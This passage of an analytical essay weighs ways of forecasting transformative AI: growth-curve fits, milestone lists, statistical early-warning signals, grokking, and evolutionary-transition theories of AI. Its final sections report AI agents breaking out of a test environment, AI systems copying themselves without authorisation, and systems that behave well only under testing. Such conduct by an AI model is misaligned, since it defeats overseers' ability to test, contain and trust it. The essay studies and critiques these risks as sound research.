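Roodman tested how much such errors matter. A database that climate modellers use gives the uncertainty in population as 100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700. Lowering all his figures in line with these margins moved the median date only to 2050, and raising them moved it only to 2043. This is a useful check on errors that all run in one direction, but it doesn't show what would happen if the estimates were too high in one millennium and too low in the next. Errors of that kind could create or hide a gradual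 acceleration.

In the discussion below his post, Garfinkel reports fitting the growth equation to population up to 1700, before industry could influence the result. His range for b was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so the data were compatible with exponential growth (b = 0). Roodman replied that Garfinkel had concentrated on rejecting b = 1, the value in Kremer's theory, although any value above 0 leads to infinity. Much of Garfinkel's range is above 0. Garfinkel put little weight on the result because he didn't trust the data.

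One commenter offered a simpler argument that growth had accelerated before industry. Suppose the world economy grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years (5^(10,000/1,700)). Starting from Roodman's figure of $1.6 billion, the economy at the time of the Roman Empire would then have been more than a quarter as large as in 2019, and the data could not plausibly be wrong by that much.

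The argument works against constant growth since 10,000 BC, but not against Hanson's model, in which farming became the dominant growth mode only around 4900 BC. It also depends on how much output grew between the years 0 and 1500. The same commenter noted that if output only doubled in that period, constant growth implies about a 100-fold increase from 10,000 BC to the year 0, which is far more believable.

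Better evidence might come from separate regions. Garfinkel collected research that uses radiocarbon dates as a rough guide to past population. It suggests that growth jumped at different times in different places, when intensive farming began there. Roodman called this his favourite part of the paper and accepts that growth may well come in episodes. But Garfinkel thinks there is about a 1 in 3 chance that the radiocarbon evidence is almost useless for this question. One commenter suspected that researchers had dated the start of intensive farming by looking for the point where growth rose, which would guarantee that the two coincided.

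*A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with an accelerating loop. That seems fair for the broad shape of the curve, but the ancient data are too weak to show whether growth followed a hyperbola or a few jumps.

### The slowdown and the broken loop

The modern figures are much better, and they fit the hyperbola less well. According to an Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth, output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Population growth has slowed. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Economists call this the demographic transition, and it breaks the loop at the step where more output leads to more people.

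Roodman replies that economists have no good theory of why growth should stay constant. In the standard models it does so because the economist assumes that some input, such as technology, grows at a fixed rate. If every input depends on output, growth typically speeds up or dies away. He also considers the objection that ideas are getting harder to find. In the example economy he uses, each advance would have to make the next one far harder than American data since 1930 suggest before this prevented an explosion. (The exponent for this effect would have to be below −9, while he estimates it at about −3.)

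This reply shows that steady growth needs an explanation, but not that it is about to end. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that productivity grows by roughly constant amounts, which is slower than growing by a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 each year, its growth rate falls from 2% to 1% by the time it reaches 200. Philippon (2023) looks further back in *Additive Growth* and finds that the size of the yearly increase rose around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Productivity is output for a given amount of labour and capital, so these results don't directly contradict a curve for total output, but they fit better with occasional breaks than with an acceleration that never stops.

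AI might restore the loop, because the economy could use extra output to make more computers, and AI systems running on them could produce ideas. Growth would then no longer depend on births. As a reader of the essay on 1960 remarked, AI systems can copy themselves. The Open Philanthropy report finds it plausible on economic grounds that sufficiently advanced AI would raise growth above 30% a year.

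The mechanism is reasonable, but it makes the hyperbola much less useful for predicting when AI will arrive. If the loop has been broken since about 1960 and only AI can restore it, then the old curve can resume only after sufficiently capable AI exists. A forecaster who uses the curve's date of 2047 to conclude that AI will arrive by then is therefore assuming the conclusion. The fit may still help estimate how fast growth could become once AI arrives.

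### What each curve leads a forecaster to expect

Hanson's modes allow for a new break, with AI a natural candidate for its cause, but they constrain the timing only loosely. They also suggest that aggregate growth would give little warning. In Hanson's illustration of a new mode, the growth rate in 2040 is less than 0.4% above its previous level (a rate of 4% would still be below 4.016%). The effect becomes noticeable in 2041, and six years later the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between 2 million BC and 2040.

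Hanson thinks a new mode may exist on a small scale before it affects the whole economy. For example, the number of scientific journals doubled roughly every 15 years from about 1750, when world output took around a century to double. But he points out that most fast-growing activities slow down as they run into the limits of the wider economy. Someone who noticed the journals in 1750 would still have needed a reason to think they mattered more than other things that were growing quickly.

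The hyperbola needs no separate event. AI would be how an acceleration thousands of years old continued, and 2047 would be when the equation stops making sense, without marking any particular invention. Because the curve predicts continuous acceleration, it is easier to check before 2047. With b = 0.55, reaching infinity in 2047 would require the world economy to grow by about 9% a year in 2027 and 18% in 2037. Growth that stayed near 3 or 4% would be evidence against the curve long before 2047, but not against a new mode.

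### Dates from lists of milestones

Some writers list major historical events, which seem to come faster and faster, instead of measuring output. Kurzweil's best-known chart uses milestones from the origin of life to the computer, many from lists Modis collected. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a similar list, in which each interval was roughly 2.7 times shorter than the one before. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found that the intervals in his own list roughly halved each time and converged around 2040. Extending any such list gives an end date, because intervals that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total.

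An author can produce this pattern even if history did not accelerate. Suppose one historian writes in 1500 and another in 2000, and each picks an important event from 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years earlier.

| Years before the author's time | Event chosen in 1500 | Event chosen in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 700 | 1200 |
| 400 | 1100 | 1600 |
| 200 | 1300 | 1800 |
| 100 | 1400 | 1900 |
| 50 | 1450 | 1950 |

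In both lists the gaps are 400, 200, 100 and 50 years. If they keep halving, the remaining gaps add up to another 50 years, so the first historian finds that history converges on 1500 and the second on 2000. Each event is twice as far from the historian's own time as the event after it, which makes the events evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Any author who spaces events this way will find that history converges on their own time.

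People may well choose events like this without meaning to. Schmidhuber suggested that his pattern might only reflect how people allocate memory, with both individuals and history books giving about as much space to the last few decades as to the several centuries before them. Better records of recent events would have the same effect. Combining many lists, as Modis did, evens out personal preferences but can't correct a bias that all the lists share.

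A list from 1947 fits this suspicion fairly well. Roodman reports that François Meyer identified four upswings in human development, in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. They came about 6,400, 2,500, 850 and 200 years before 1947, so each was between 2.6 and 4.3 times as far back as the next. Each gap between upswings is about 40% as long as the one before it. Continuing the series gives another upswing around 2010 and an end around 2180, about 140 years after Schmidhuber's.

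If history converged on a date, lists written in different centuries should point to the same one, but if the pattern comes from memory, later lists should point to later dates. Lists made within a single lifetime can't test this properly, and until someone does, the lists don't independently support either growth curve.

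## Testing for statistical warning signs before a transition

Fitting a growth curve is one way to forecast a transition without knowing its cause. Another is to watch how a system recovers from small disturbances. In theory, very different systems begin to fluctuate in the same way as they approach a tipping point, where a small push can move them into another state. If this were true of societies, transitions with different causes, such as the rise of farming, states and industry, could still have common precursors.

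### Critical slowing down

A system approaching a tipping point takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances, just as a nudged ball rolls back more slowly in a bowl as the sides become shallower. Mathematicians call this critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) argued that it could give warning of sudden change in systems as different as lakes, brains and the climate.

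One of their examples is a system whose state x changes at the rate

dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b)

where c is a positive constant and a is smaller than b. The system can rest at either a or b, but only a is stable. After a small disturbance it returns to a, while a push beyond b sends it away for good. Near a, a disturbance shrinks at the rate c(b − a). If c is 1 and the two points are 1 apart, the disturbance halves in about 0.7 units of time. If they are only 0.1 apart, it takes about 7. When a and b meet, the system no longer recovers at all.

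Researchers usually can't push a society or a climate to see how fast it recovers, but small shocks hit such systems all the time. Suppose a system's distance from its normal level is y, and at each step it keeps a fraction φ of that distance and receives a new random shock:

y_next = φy + shock

Slower recovery means that φ is closer to 1, so each value resembles the last one more closely. Statisticians call this resemblance autocorrelation. Old shocks also last long enough to add to new ones, which makes the fluctuations larger. If V is the variance of the fluctuations and s² is the variance of the shocks, then V = φ²V + s², which gives

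V = s²/(1 − φ²)

When φ is 0.5, the variance is about 1.3s². When φ is 0.9, it is about 5.3s², roughly four times as large, even though the shocks are the same size. When φ is 0.99, it is about 50s².

This calculation uses no facts about fish, ice or nerve cells, which is why critical slowing down is the strongest scientific case for precursors common to unlike systems. Scheffer and colleagues also cite controlled experiments that confirmed the slowing in lasers and neurons, and an analysis of eight abrupt climate changes that found rising autocorrelation before each one. In recordings of the brain's electrical activity, variance can increase minutes before an epileptic seizure. But Scheffer and colleagues warn that the moment of a transition remains hard to predict, since a shock will often tip the system before it reaches the tipping point. Weaker versions of the same signs can also appear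 before a rapid change that involves no true tipping point.

### Tests on past societies

Farming spread through Europe between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago, and many populations grew quickly and then collapsed. In *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016) looked for slowing down before the collapses in nine regions. They estimated population from the number of radiocarbon dates for each period, assuming that more people leave more remains. In seven of the nine regions, autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse. Simulations suggested that uneven sampling, dating errors and the decay of older remains were unlikely to have produced the pattern.

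The warnings were not precise. IFLScience reports that in the area around Paris, signs appeared about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago, and the population crashed about 6,225 years ago, almost six centuries after the first sign. Garfinkel's doubts about using radiocarbon dates to estimate population also apply here.

The Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest left a much finer record, because the outermost ring of a building timber shows the year the tree was felled. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses yearly counts of felled trees to measure building activity from about AD 500 to 1300. Building fell sharply several times, and people then adopted new kinds of settlement, architecture and pottery.

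For each period before a fall, the team removed the slow trend and measured autocorrelation and the size of the fluctuations in a moving window, usually 60 years long. They then made 1,000 randomised versions of each series, with the same mixture of fast and slow fluctuations as the original, to see how often either measure would rise as consistently by chance. The table gives the p-values.

| Period before the fall in building | Rise in autocorrelation | Rise in size of fluctuations |
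|---|---|---|
| 501–684 | 0.052 | 0.001 |
| 705–871 | 0.082 | 0.003 |
| 873–1118 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| 1157–1215 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 1217–1283 | 0.613 | 0.101 |

The autocorrelation results are modest individually, but their combined p-value is 0.0038. Drought alone doesn't explain the falls, because every period also had years just as bad for maize that no fall followed. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that shortages, inequality and violence gradually made people less attached to the existing order. In their model, people consider how serious these problems are and what their neighbours think, so opinion hardly moves at first and then nearly everyone wants change at once.

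Tree-felling is a very indirect measure of such attitudes, and the team chose the dates of the falls by eye. Neither measure gave a clear sign of the largest change, when the entire remaining farming population left the region at the end of the last period. The series for that period was short, so the team may have lacked the data to detect a sign. But they think it more likely that drought and other outside pressures drove people away.

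Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016), in *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, did find signs before part of the same exodus, the emigration from Mesa Verde. The sizes of settlements and of public buildings both became more varied before people left. So whether researchers found a warning depended on what they measured. The 2016 data covered too few time periods to test for autocorrelation, and differences between villages are only loosely related to how quickly a society recovers from a shock.

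Spielmann and colleagues compared Mesa Verde with the Zuni region to the south, where people stayed. Between about 1260 and 1300, the whole Zuni population moved from small clustered houses into planned towns of 200 to 1,500 rooms, apparently without violence. Settlement sizes had become more varied there as well, but public buildings had not. They think that stable religious and political institutions helped the Zuni manage the change. This is a reasonable suggestion, but a comparison of only two regions is weak evidence for it.

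Zuni is the closest of these cases to the rise of a new order. The Neolithic study concerns population collapse and the Pueblo study concerns declines in construction, even though new ways of life followed. The difference matters because slowing down measures how firmly a system holds to its present state, not what will come next. Something new can arrive while the old order is still stable.

### When the signs mislead

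Critical slowing down requires something to push a system gradually towards a tipping point. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that a rare extreme event, or a sudden and lasting change in outside conditions, could instead knock a stable system into another state without warning. *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*, which applies the method to sleep onset, describes slowing down as happening when conditions change at a moderate speed. If they change faster than the system can respond, its fluctuations have little time to show a pattern.

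Short records also make warning signs hard to detect. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* calculates how much data is needed to detect slowing in a large system of Atlantic currents. With a 50-year window of data, a rise in variance is detectable only once the system has moved some way towards its tipping point. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation at that stage would take about 75 years of data. Closer to the tipping point, chance fluctuations would, on average, tip the system in less than 50 years, before a full window of data could be collected.

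Variance can also rise because a quantity is growing. If something grows tenfold and always fluctuates by 5%, its variance rises a hundredfold with no loss of stability. Researchers can remove the trend first, but the results depend on how they do it. Outside shocks may also become larger. In the formula above, doubling the typical shock multiplies the variance by four, about the same effect as φ rising from 0.5 to 0.9. Someone who looked only at variance could not tell a society that was losing stability from a stable one facing larger shocks.

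The most serious problem with historical tests is how researchers choose their cases. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept conditions constant, so nothing was pushing the population towards a tipping point and a sound test should have found no warning. The population still collapsed by chance in 266 runs. When they examined only the data before these collapses, they found rising variance and autocorrelation in many of the runs.

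A stable population usually recovers from a bad year. It dies out by chance only if a run of bad luck comes too quickly for it to recover. During that run, each value is close to the last and the population strays unusually far from its normal level, so autocorrelation and variance can both rise. If a researcher selects populations because they collapsed, such runs will be common in the data.

All of these populations did collapse after the warnings, but other populations in the same position would usually have recovered, so a forecaster who predicted collapse each time would mostly have been wrong. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) extends the point to any unusually large chance fluctuation, which raises the variance whether or not a transition follows.

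The Neolithic and Pueblo studies are open to this objection because they examined periods known to end in a collapse or a fall in building. The randomised series in the Pueblo study show that the rises were unlikely in ordinary data with similar fluctuations, but not that they were unlikely in data selected for ending in a fall. Boettiger and Hastings had more success with a method that fits a specific model of an approaching tipping point, which raised no false alarms in 266 runs. They don't claim that it is immune to the bias, though, and recommend repeated experiments, in which researchers can count all the cases, but the Neolithic can't be repeated.

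### How often an alarm would be false

Even a fairly good warning sign can be wrong most of the time if transitions are rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a sign appears before 80% of transitions and in 20% of ordinary periods, and that 2% of periods end in a transition. Out of 1,000 periods:

- 20 end in a transition, and the sign appears in 16 of them.
- 980 do not, and the sign appears in 196 of them.

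The sign therefore appears 212 times and is followed by a transition 16 times, so the chance of a transition after seeing it is about 7.5%. That is nearly four times the base rate and may justify some inexpensive preparations, but more than nine in ten alarms are false. For the chance to reach 50%, the sign would have to appear in only about 1.6% of ordinary periods instead of 20%.

Each of the three percentages is hard to obtain. A study of past collapses can estimate the first, but the estimate is probably too high because it counts chance collapses as successes. Estimating the second requires running the same test on periods without a collapse. The third, the base rate, has no agreed value for transformative AI. If it were 0.2% instead of 2%, the chance of a transition after an alarm would be about 0.8%.

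Watching more indicators makes false alarms more frequent. If ten independent indicators each give a false alarm in 20% of ordinary periods, at least one will do so in 89% of those periods (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A forecaster who searches many series for something unusual will therefore nearly always find it.

### Finding a suitable series for AI

To use this method for AI, a forecaster would need a quantity that normally returns to some level after a shock, a slow change that might be weakening its tendency to return, and a long record of frequent measurements. The most obvious measures of AI progress, test scores and computing power, don't qualify because they mostly go up and no force pulls them back to an earlier level. New models also arrive in discrete releases, each of which may be a large shock to whatever the forecaster is measuring.

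World output suits this kind of test a little better, because economies recover from recessions and one could test whether recovery is slowing. But neither Hanson's growth modes nor the hyperbola gives much reason to expect slower recovery before a transition. A new mode overtakes the old one without destabilising it, and the hyperbola has no stable state from which the economy could tip. Even a perfect economic record might therefore contain no warning signs.

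Financial markets offer long records with many observations, but traders profit from any pattern that predicts prices, which tends to remove it. Scheffer and colleagues also note that markets are sometimes unusually calm before an abrupt change, the opposite of the rising variance expected before a transition.

Narrower series may suit the method better. Monthly hours worked by translators, for example, might fluctuate around a fairly stable level for years. If AI slowly reduced demand for their work, and if training courses would close once too few people entered the profession, there could be a real tipping point, and hours might recover more slowly from each downturn as it approached. Slower recovery would then be a useful warning about translation, but not about the whole economy.

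### Warning signs in the training of neural networks

Researchers have much better data for this method inside AI systems. They can measure a neural network at every step of its training and repeat the training many times. They can also include runs in which no sudden change occurs, instead of selecting only the cases that had one.

The sudden change researchers have studied most is called grokking. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) describes a network that soon learns to answer nearly all its training examples correctly but does no better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples jumps to perfect. A common test is arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network seems to memorise the answers first and find the rule later.

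The jump looks less sudden when researchers measure what is happening inside the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that for this kind of addition, researchers can follow parts of the network's eventual solution, which appear as wave-like patterns, before accuracy on new examples improves. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) measures synergy, the information that neurons carry together but not separately. In small networks, early peaks in synergy can predict whether grokking will occur.

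These measures are closer to leading indicators than to statistical warning signs, because they depend on a theory of what the network is learning. Researchers know what to look for in clock arithmetic because they know the rule, but they have no comparable description of what a network would need to learn to do original research.

There is also some evidence of critical slowing down. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) studies a simple setting in which the memorising solution and the general one exchange stability at a critical point, much as a and b do in the equation above. Near that point, training can stay close to an almost stable solution for a very long time. The paper conjectures that grokking has a similar cause in other settings. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a framework for predicting grokking and cites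 the 2009 work on tipping points.

However, *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the delay to chance. In this account, a network stays stuck in a poor state until random variation in training knocks it out. The variation arises because each training step uses a small random batch of examples. The logarithm of the expected wait is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the network. If this relationship held exactly, doubling the batch size at the same learning rate would turn an expected wait of 1,000 steps into one of a million.

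A developer could then estimate the average wait but not when a particular run would jump. A gradual approach to a critical point should produce slowing down, but a chance escape from a stable state need not. Any rise in variance just before such an escape could be the kind of false signal that Boettiger and Hastings found. Researchers have not settled which explanation is right, or whether one covers every case. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) lists several rival accounts, including one in which grokking is not a phase transition but resembles the slow settling of glass.

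Most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks, and researchers disagree about how closely the apparently sudden abilities of large language models resemble these transitions. A reliable warning sign would still let developers pause a training run and test the network before continuing. But it would predict a change in one ability of one network, not AI's effect on society.

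## Judging whether AI is itself an evolutionary transition

A jump in one network's ability is tiny compared with the transitions that biologists study. But some researchers now apply the theory of evolutionary transitions to AI as a whole, and argue that AI is the next transition or could become part of one. If they are right, a forecaster could watch for the conditions the theory requires for a transition.

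The usual criteria for a transition in individuality are a fair test of these proposals. The larger unit has to reproduce, its offspring have to resemble it, and differences between such units have to affect how many offspring they leave.

### A society of minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that every earlier jump in intelligence came from a new social unit, never from better individual brains. They write that primate intelligence rose with the size of the social group, and that language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to rediscover it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored that knowledge in institutions, so a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. Language models learn from the record of all this. They conclude that the next jump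 will also be "plural, social, and deeply entangled with its forebears", and reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself until it surpasses everyone.

They also cite an experiment on reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The models produced something like a debate between several viewpoints, and strengthening the debate made their answers more accurate. But this debate happens inside one model, so the result is equally consistent with a single powerful mind arguing with itself.

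Evans and colleagues think this plural intelligence can grow only if AI agents have their own versions of courts and markets, with fixed roles and rules. If they are right, a forecaster would look for such institutions and for mixed teams of people and agents. Evans and colleagues see early glimpses of this in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They also say the intelligence explosion is in a sense "already here", which would leave no future turning point for a forecaster to predict.

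The proposal fits the biological criteria poorly. Evans and colleagues describe agents that split a task among copies and recombine the results, but such a team dissolves when the task is done and leaves no daughter teams that inherit its organisation. Selection between teams therefore can't produce cumulative change. Their historical examples have the same problem, since people who speak and write still reproduce as individuals. Evans and colleagues therefore rely on the broad class of transitions, for which nobody has shown a common mechanism.

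Evans and colleagues' list of examples is also selective. Octopuses became intelligent although they mostly live alone. Evans and colleagues could reply that octopuses never had an intelligence explosion, but they would need a definition of "explosion" that doesn't already require a society. AI may well turn out to be many systems rather than one for ordinary reasons, such as the cost of running one huge system, but the evolutionary record adds little support for that forecast.

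### Humans and AI as one individual

In 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed that humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual, much as two microbes once became the eukaryotic cell. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a version in which humans would supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information. The Santa Fe Institute adds that humans might become parts of an entity that AI coordinates.

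Rainey and Hochberg point to three early signs that humans and AI may be merging into a new individual. AI already influences whom people marry, what jobs they get and how they are educated. People train AI, which then shapes how people behave. And people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. These signs are weak evidence, because writing and electricity also changed careers and marriages, and most people would struggle without them, but neither has merged with us.

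The signs do not include heredity. An earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023), required that children inherit the interactions with AI that affect survival and reproduction. Suppose the law gave every child an AI system that carried over what the parents' systems had learned. Families and their AI systems would then reproduce as units, and children's units would resemble their parents'. If some combinations of family and AI system led to more children than others, selection could act on the combination.

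Rainey calls some transitions of this kind "imminently realizable", since a society could adopt such a rule without waiting for any biological change. But the rule would only let selection begin. Ten human generations take 250 to 300 years, so the transition could finish centuries after the rule is adopted, and AI could transform the economy long before then.

Selection could work faster between larger groups. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, interprets the proposal as a shift from competition between cultures to competition between hybrids of culture and AI. McShea and Nejad Kourki's objection that societies seldom reproduce applies to this idea.

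Even a successful merger need not produce a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a human–AI composite could have some properties of an evolutionary individual but still need further organisation to be a cognitive one. Forecasting a merger is therefore different from forecasting AGI. The Max Planck Institute says the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how societies and governments shape the relationship. If so, forecasters can't date it from trends in AI capability.

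### A new part from within

Most theories of transitions begin with separate lineages that join. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes another possibility, in which a lineage produces a new component itself and later makes it part of what parents pass on. This fits AI better than the origin of the eukaryotic cell does, because people made AI and did not encounter it as an independent organism.

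Biology has partial precedents. Some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish spread between animals and have evolved for many generations as separate lineages. They show that something produced inside a body can start to evolve separately, although they remain parasites. Experiments with microbes come closer to a transition. Mutant cells that exploited simple groups could, under the right conditions, help to start new groups, somewhat as eggs and sperm start new bodies.

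Rainey describes three routes by which AI might become such a component:

1. AI systems persist and improve through updates but leave no offspring. They change which people do well. Present language models broadly fit this description.
2. AI systems form evolving lineages of their own, and humans enter lasting partnerships with them.
3. Parents pass AI systems on to their children, as in the 2023 proposal.

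Rainey thinks only replicating lineages and inherited AI could produce a composite that reproduces, and inherited AI is the clearest candidate. But whether natural selection requires reproduction is disputed. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that selection can act on things that persist without reproducing. If so, AI systems that companies keep updating might count as evolving in a Darwinian sense, but they would still not form a new individual with humans by Rainey's criteria.

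Businesses could provide a faster route to an evolutionary transition than families. They vary and compete, but they don't usually reproduce. Rainey suggests that if an AI system held a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, copies of it could recruit new people and create similar firms. The market would favour firms whose descendants were most like them, and employees who followed the AI system's decisions would be more likely to keep their jobs. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, also treats organisations of this kind as the unit that undergoes the transition.

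Fast-food chains are a reason for some caution, because they already copy detailed routines into new branches and recruit new staff each time, yet this just makes the company bigger. For selection to act on firms as Rainey describes, daughter firms would have to found daughters of their own and pass on their differences. A researcher could check this by tracing which firms descend from which, and descent of that kind would be much better evidence than growing dependence on AI.

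Rainey also warns that the lineage that starts a transition need not end up in control. In the eukaryotic cell, the archaeon gave rise to the controlling nucleus, while the bacterium lost most of its genes and became the mitochondrion. Humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position. Rainey's paper sets out how people could recognise a transition but doesn't predict that one will happen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026).

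### AI as an evolving population

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry worry about AI that evolves without merging with people. Szathmáry also helped draw up the original list of transitions. Their April 2026 paper, whose abstract The Living Library reprints, is about "evolvable AI", whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Humans decide which systems reproduce in a breeder scenario, while in an ecosystem scenario selection comes from an open environment and human control weakens. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception to evolve in the ecosystem scenario, because simple digital organisms in sealed simulations have evolved such behaviour.

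*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* helps to make the distinction precise. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) separates the choice of which systems get successors from the design of those successors. In general form, the expected number of systems of type j in the next generation is

n′ⱼ = Σᵢ nᵢ fᵢ Kᵢⱼ

Here nᵢ is the current number of systems of type i, fᵢ is the number of successors each one gets, and Kᵢⱼ is the fraction of those successors of type j. For example, if 10 systems get 3 successors each and a fifth of the successors are of a new type, the next generation has 10 × 3 × 0.2 = 6 systems of the new type. When AI designs AI, the programs determine K. Humans still control f, at least at first, because they decide which systems get computing power. They keep that control in a breeder scenario but lose it in an ecosystem scenario.

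AI in an ecosystem scenario could clearly meet the criteria of reproduction, heredity and selection. But the AI systems would meet them individually, as most bacteria do, without forming a larger unit. Müller and his co-authors speak of a possible "Life 2.0", and their scenario resembles a second origin of life more than a transition in individuality.

Their most distinctive suggestion for forecasters is that the point at which AI can evolve towards greater complexity may be a more critical milestone than AGI. They also suggest that the danger could come well before AI matches people. In a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns that AI could replace or at least dominate humans.

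### Whether people are still the breeders

The main published criticism is that AI development looks like domestication. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, agree that AI reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. But they argue that selection by people who want obedient, helpful systems need not produce selfish ones.

One disputed example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the more successful versions produce further versions. Müller and his colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that it is still selective breeding, because humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. He seems right about this case.

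Müller and his co-authors have two better objections. The first is that farmers bred animals for traits such as coat colour, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could close the gap in ability that lets people stay in control. The second is that no single breeder is in charge when anyone can copy and modify a model. Boudry replies that countless medieval farmers bred crops without central control, and that chess programs became far better than any human without becoming harder to control. The chess example is not very reassuring, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board.

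Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge complex AI only by how it behaves, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this carries some risk but points out that breeders selected dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics.

Suppose breeders test 1,000 AI systems, of which 500 are untrustworthy, and 50 of those 500 always behave well during tests. One round of testing removes the other 450 untrustworthy systems. About 9% of the remaining 550 are untrustworthy, and repeating the same tests will never lower that figure. Selective breeding can therefore control the traits breeders can see, but it does not guarantee safety.

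Boudry also doubts that evolution explains deceptive behaviour in present models. A moth that mimics another species survives to reproduce because it fools predators, but a deployed language model does not produce descendants by fooling its user. This is a good argument against a Darwinian explanation, but a deceptive system can do harm whatever caused its behaviour.

Some of Boudry's readers objected that AI agents built on OpenAI models had recently broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. These cases are evidence that developers can lose control of a system, but they don't show that the variants best at evading control became more common in a population over generations. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the copying is not yet a result of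 evolution, but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

Researchers would need agreed measurements to settle such arguments. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking five things: whether a system can create new instances on its own, whether changes persist in its successors, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and how much access the system has to the outside world. It also calls for developers to record which systems descend from which. But nobody has yet set a measurable threshold at which breeding becomes an ecosystem, so there is no agreed way to judge whether a forecast of when AI will "start evolving" has come true.

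### One framework, several futures

| Proposal | Unit that changes | Enabling conditions | Expected outcome | One event or drawn out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Societies of people and AI agents | Many interacting agents, with institutions to organise them | Plural intelligence, with humans still involved | Drawn out and already under way |
| Rainey and Hochberg | Humans and AI together | Deep dependence, and selection on the combination | One integrated individual, perhaps with AI coordinating humans | Drawn out |
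| Rainey (2026) | A human lineage or firm that includes AI | Reproduction and inheritance of the combination | A new individual, possibly with humans in a subordinate role | Drawn out, though a rule of inheritance could start on a known date |
| Müller and colleagues | Lineages of AI systems | Copying with inherited variation, outside human control | An arms race that humans could lose | Possibly a sudden loss of control, then continuing evolution |

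These outcomes are hard to reconcile, because humans can't both merge with AI into one individual and lose to it as a separate competitor, at least not with the same AI systems. Different starting conditions don't fully explain the disagreement. Rainey's partnership with replicating AI and the ecosystem scenario start from much the same condition, AI lineages that evolve independently. Yet Rainey hopes that the partners' interests could become aligned, while allowing that conflict is possible, and Müller and his co-authors expect conflict.

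Biology gives some guidance about which is more likely. Partners that can reproduce only together tend to share interests, while a guest that can spread to new hosts may do well by exploiting its present one. A forecaster would therefore need to know how AI systems will spread. That depends on engineering, law and markets, and evolutionary theory takes it as an input.

The theory constrains dates even less. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, an introduction to a collection of papers, compares three versions of a human transition. In one, humans and their culture formed a larger unit over 500,000 years ago. In Carmel's, whole societies are gradually turning into organisms. In Rainey's, the transition lies in the future and involves AI. The introduction also raises the question of how to assess guesses about a higher-level unit that may not exist yet. If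 the theory can place a transition in the distant past, the present or the future, accepting it doesn't help to choose a date. It is still useful for defining what would count as a transition and for rejecting proposed transitions that lack heredity or selection.

### Changes in how information flows

Another definition of transitions may suit AI better because it doesn't require a new reproducing individual. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron and colleagues (2023) emphasise changes that alter what can evolve afterwards. Chromosomes, for example, may first have spread because linked genes are copied together and so compete less with one another. Once chromosomes existed, organisms could evolve gene networks that separate replicators could not have formed. In cognition, the comparable transitions are changes in how information flows through a nervous system.

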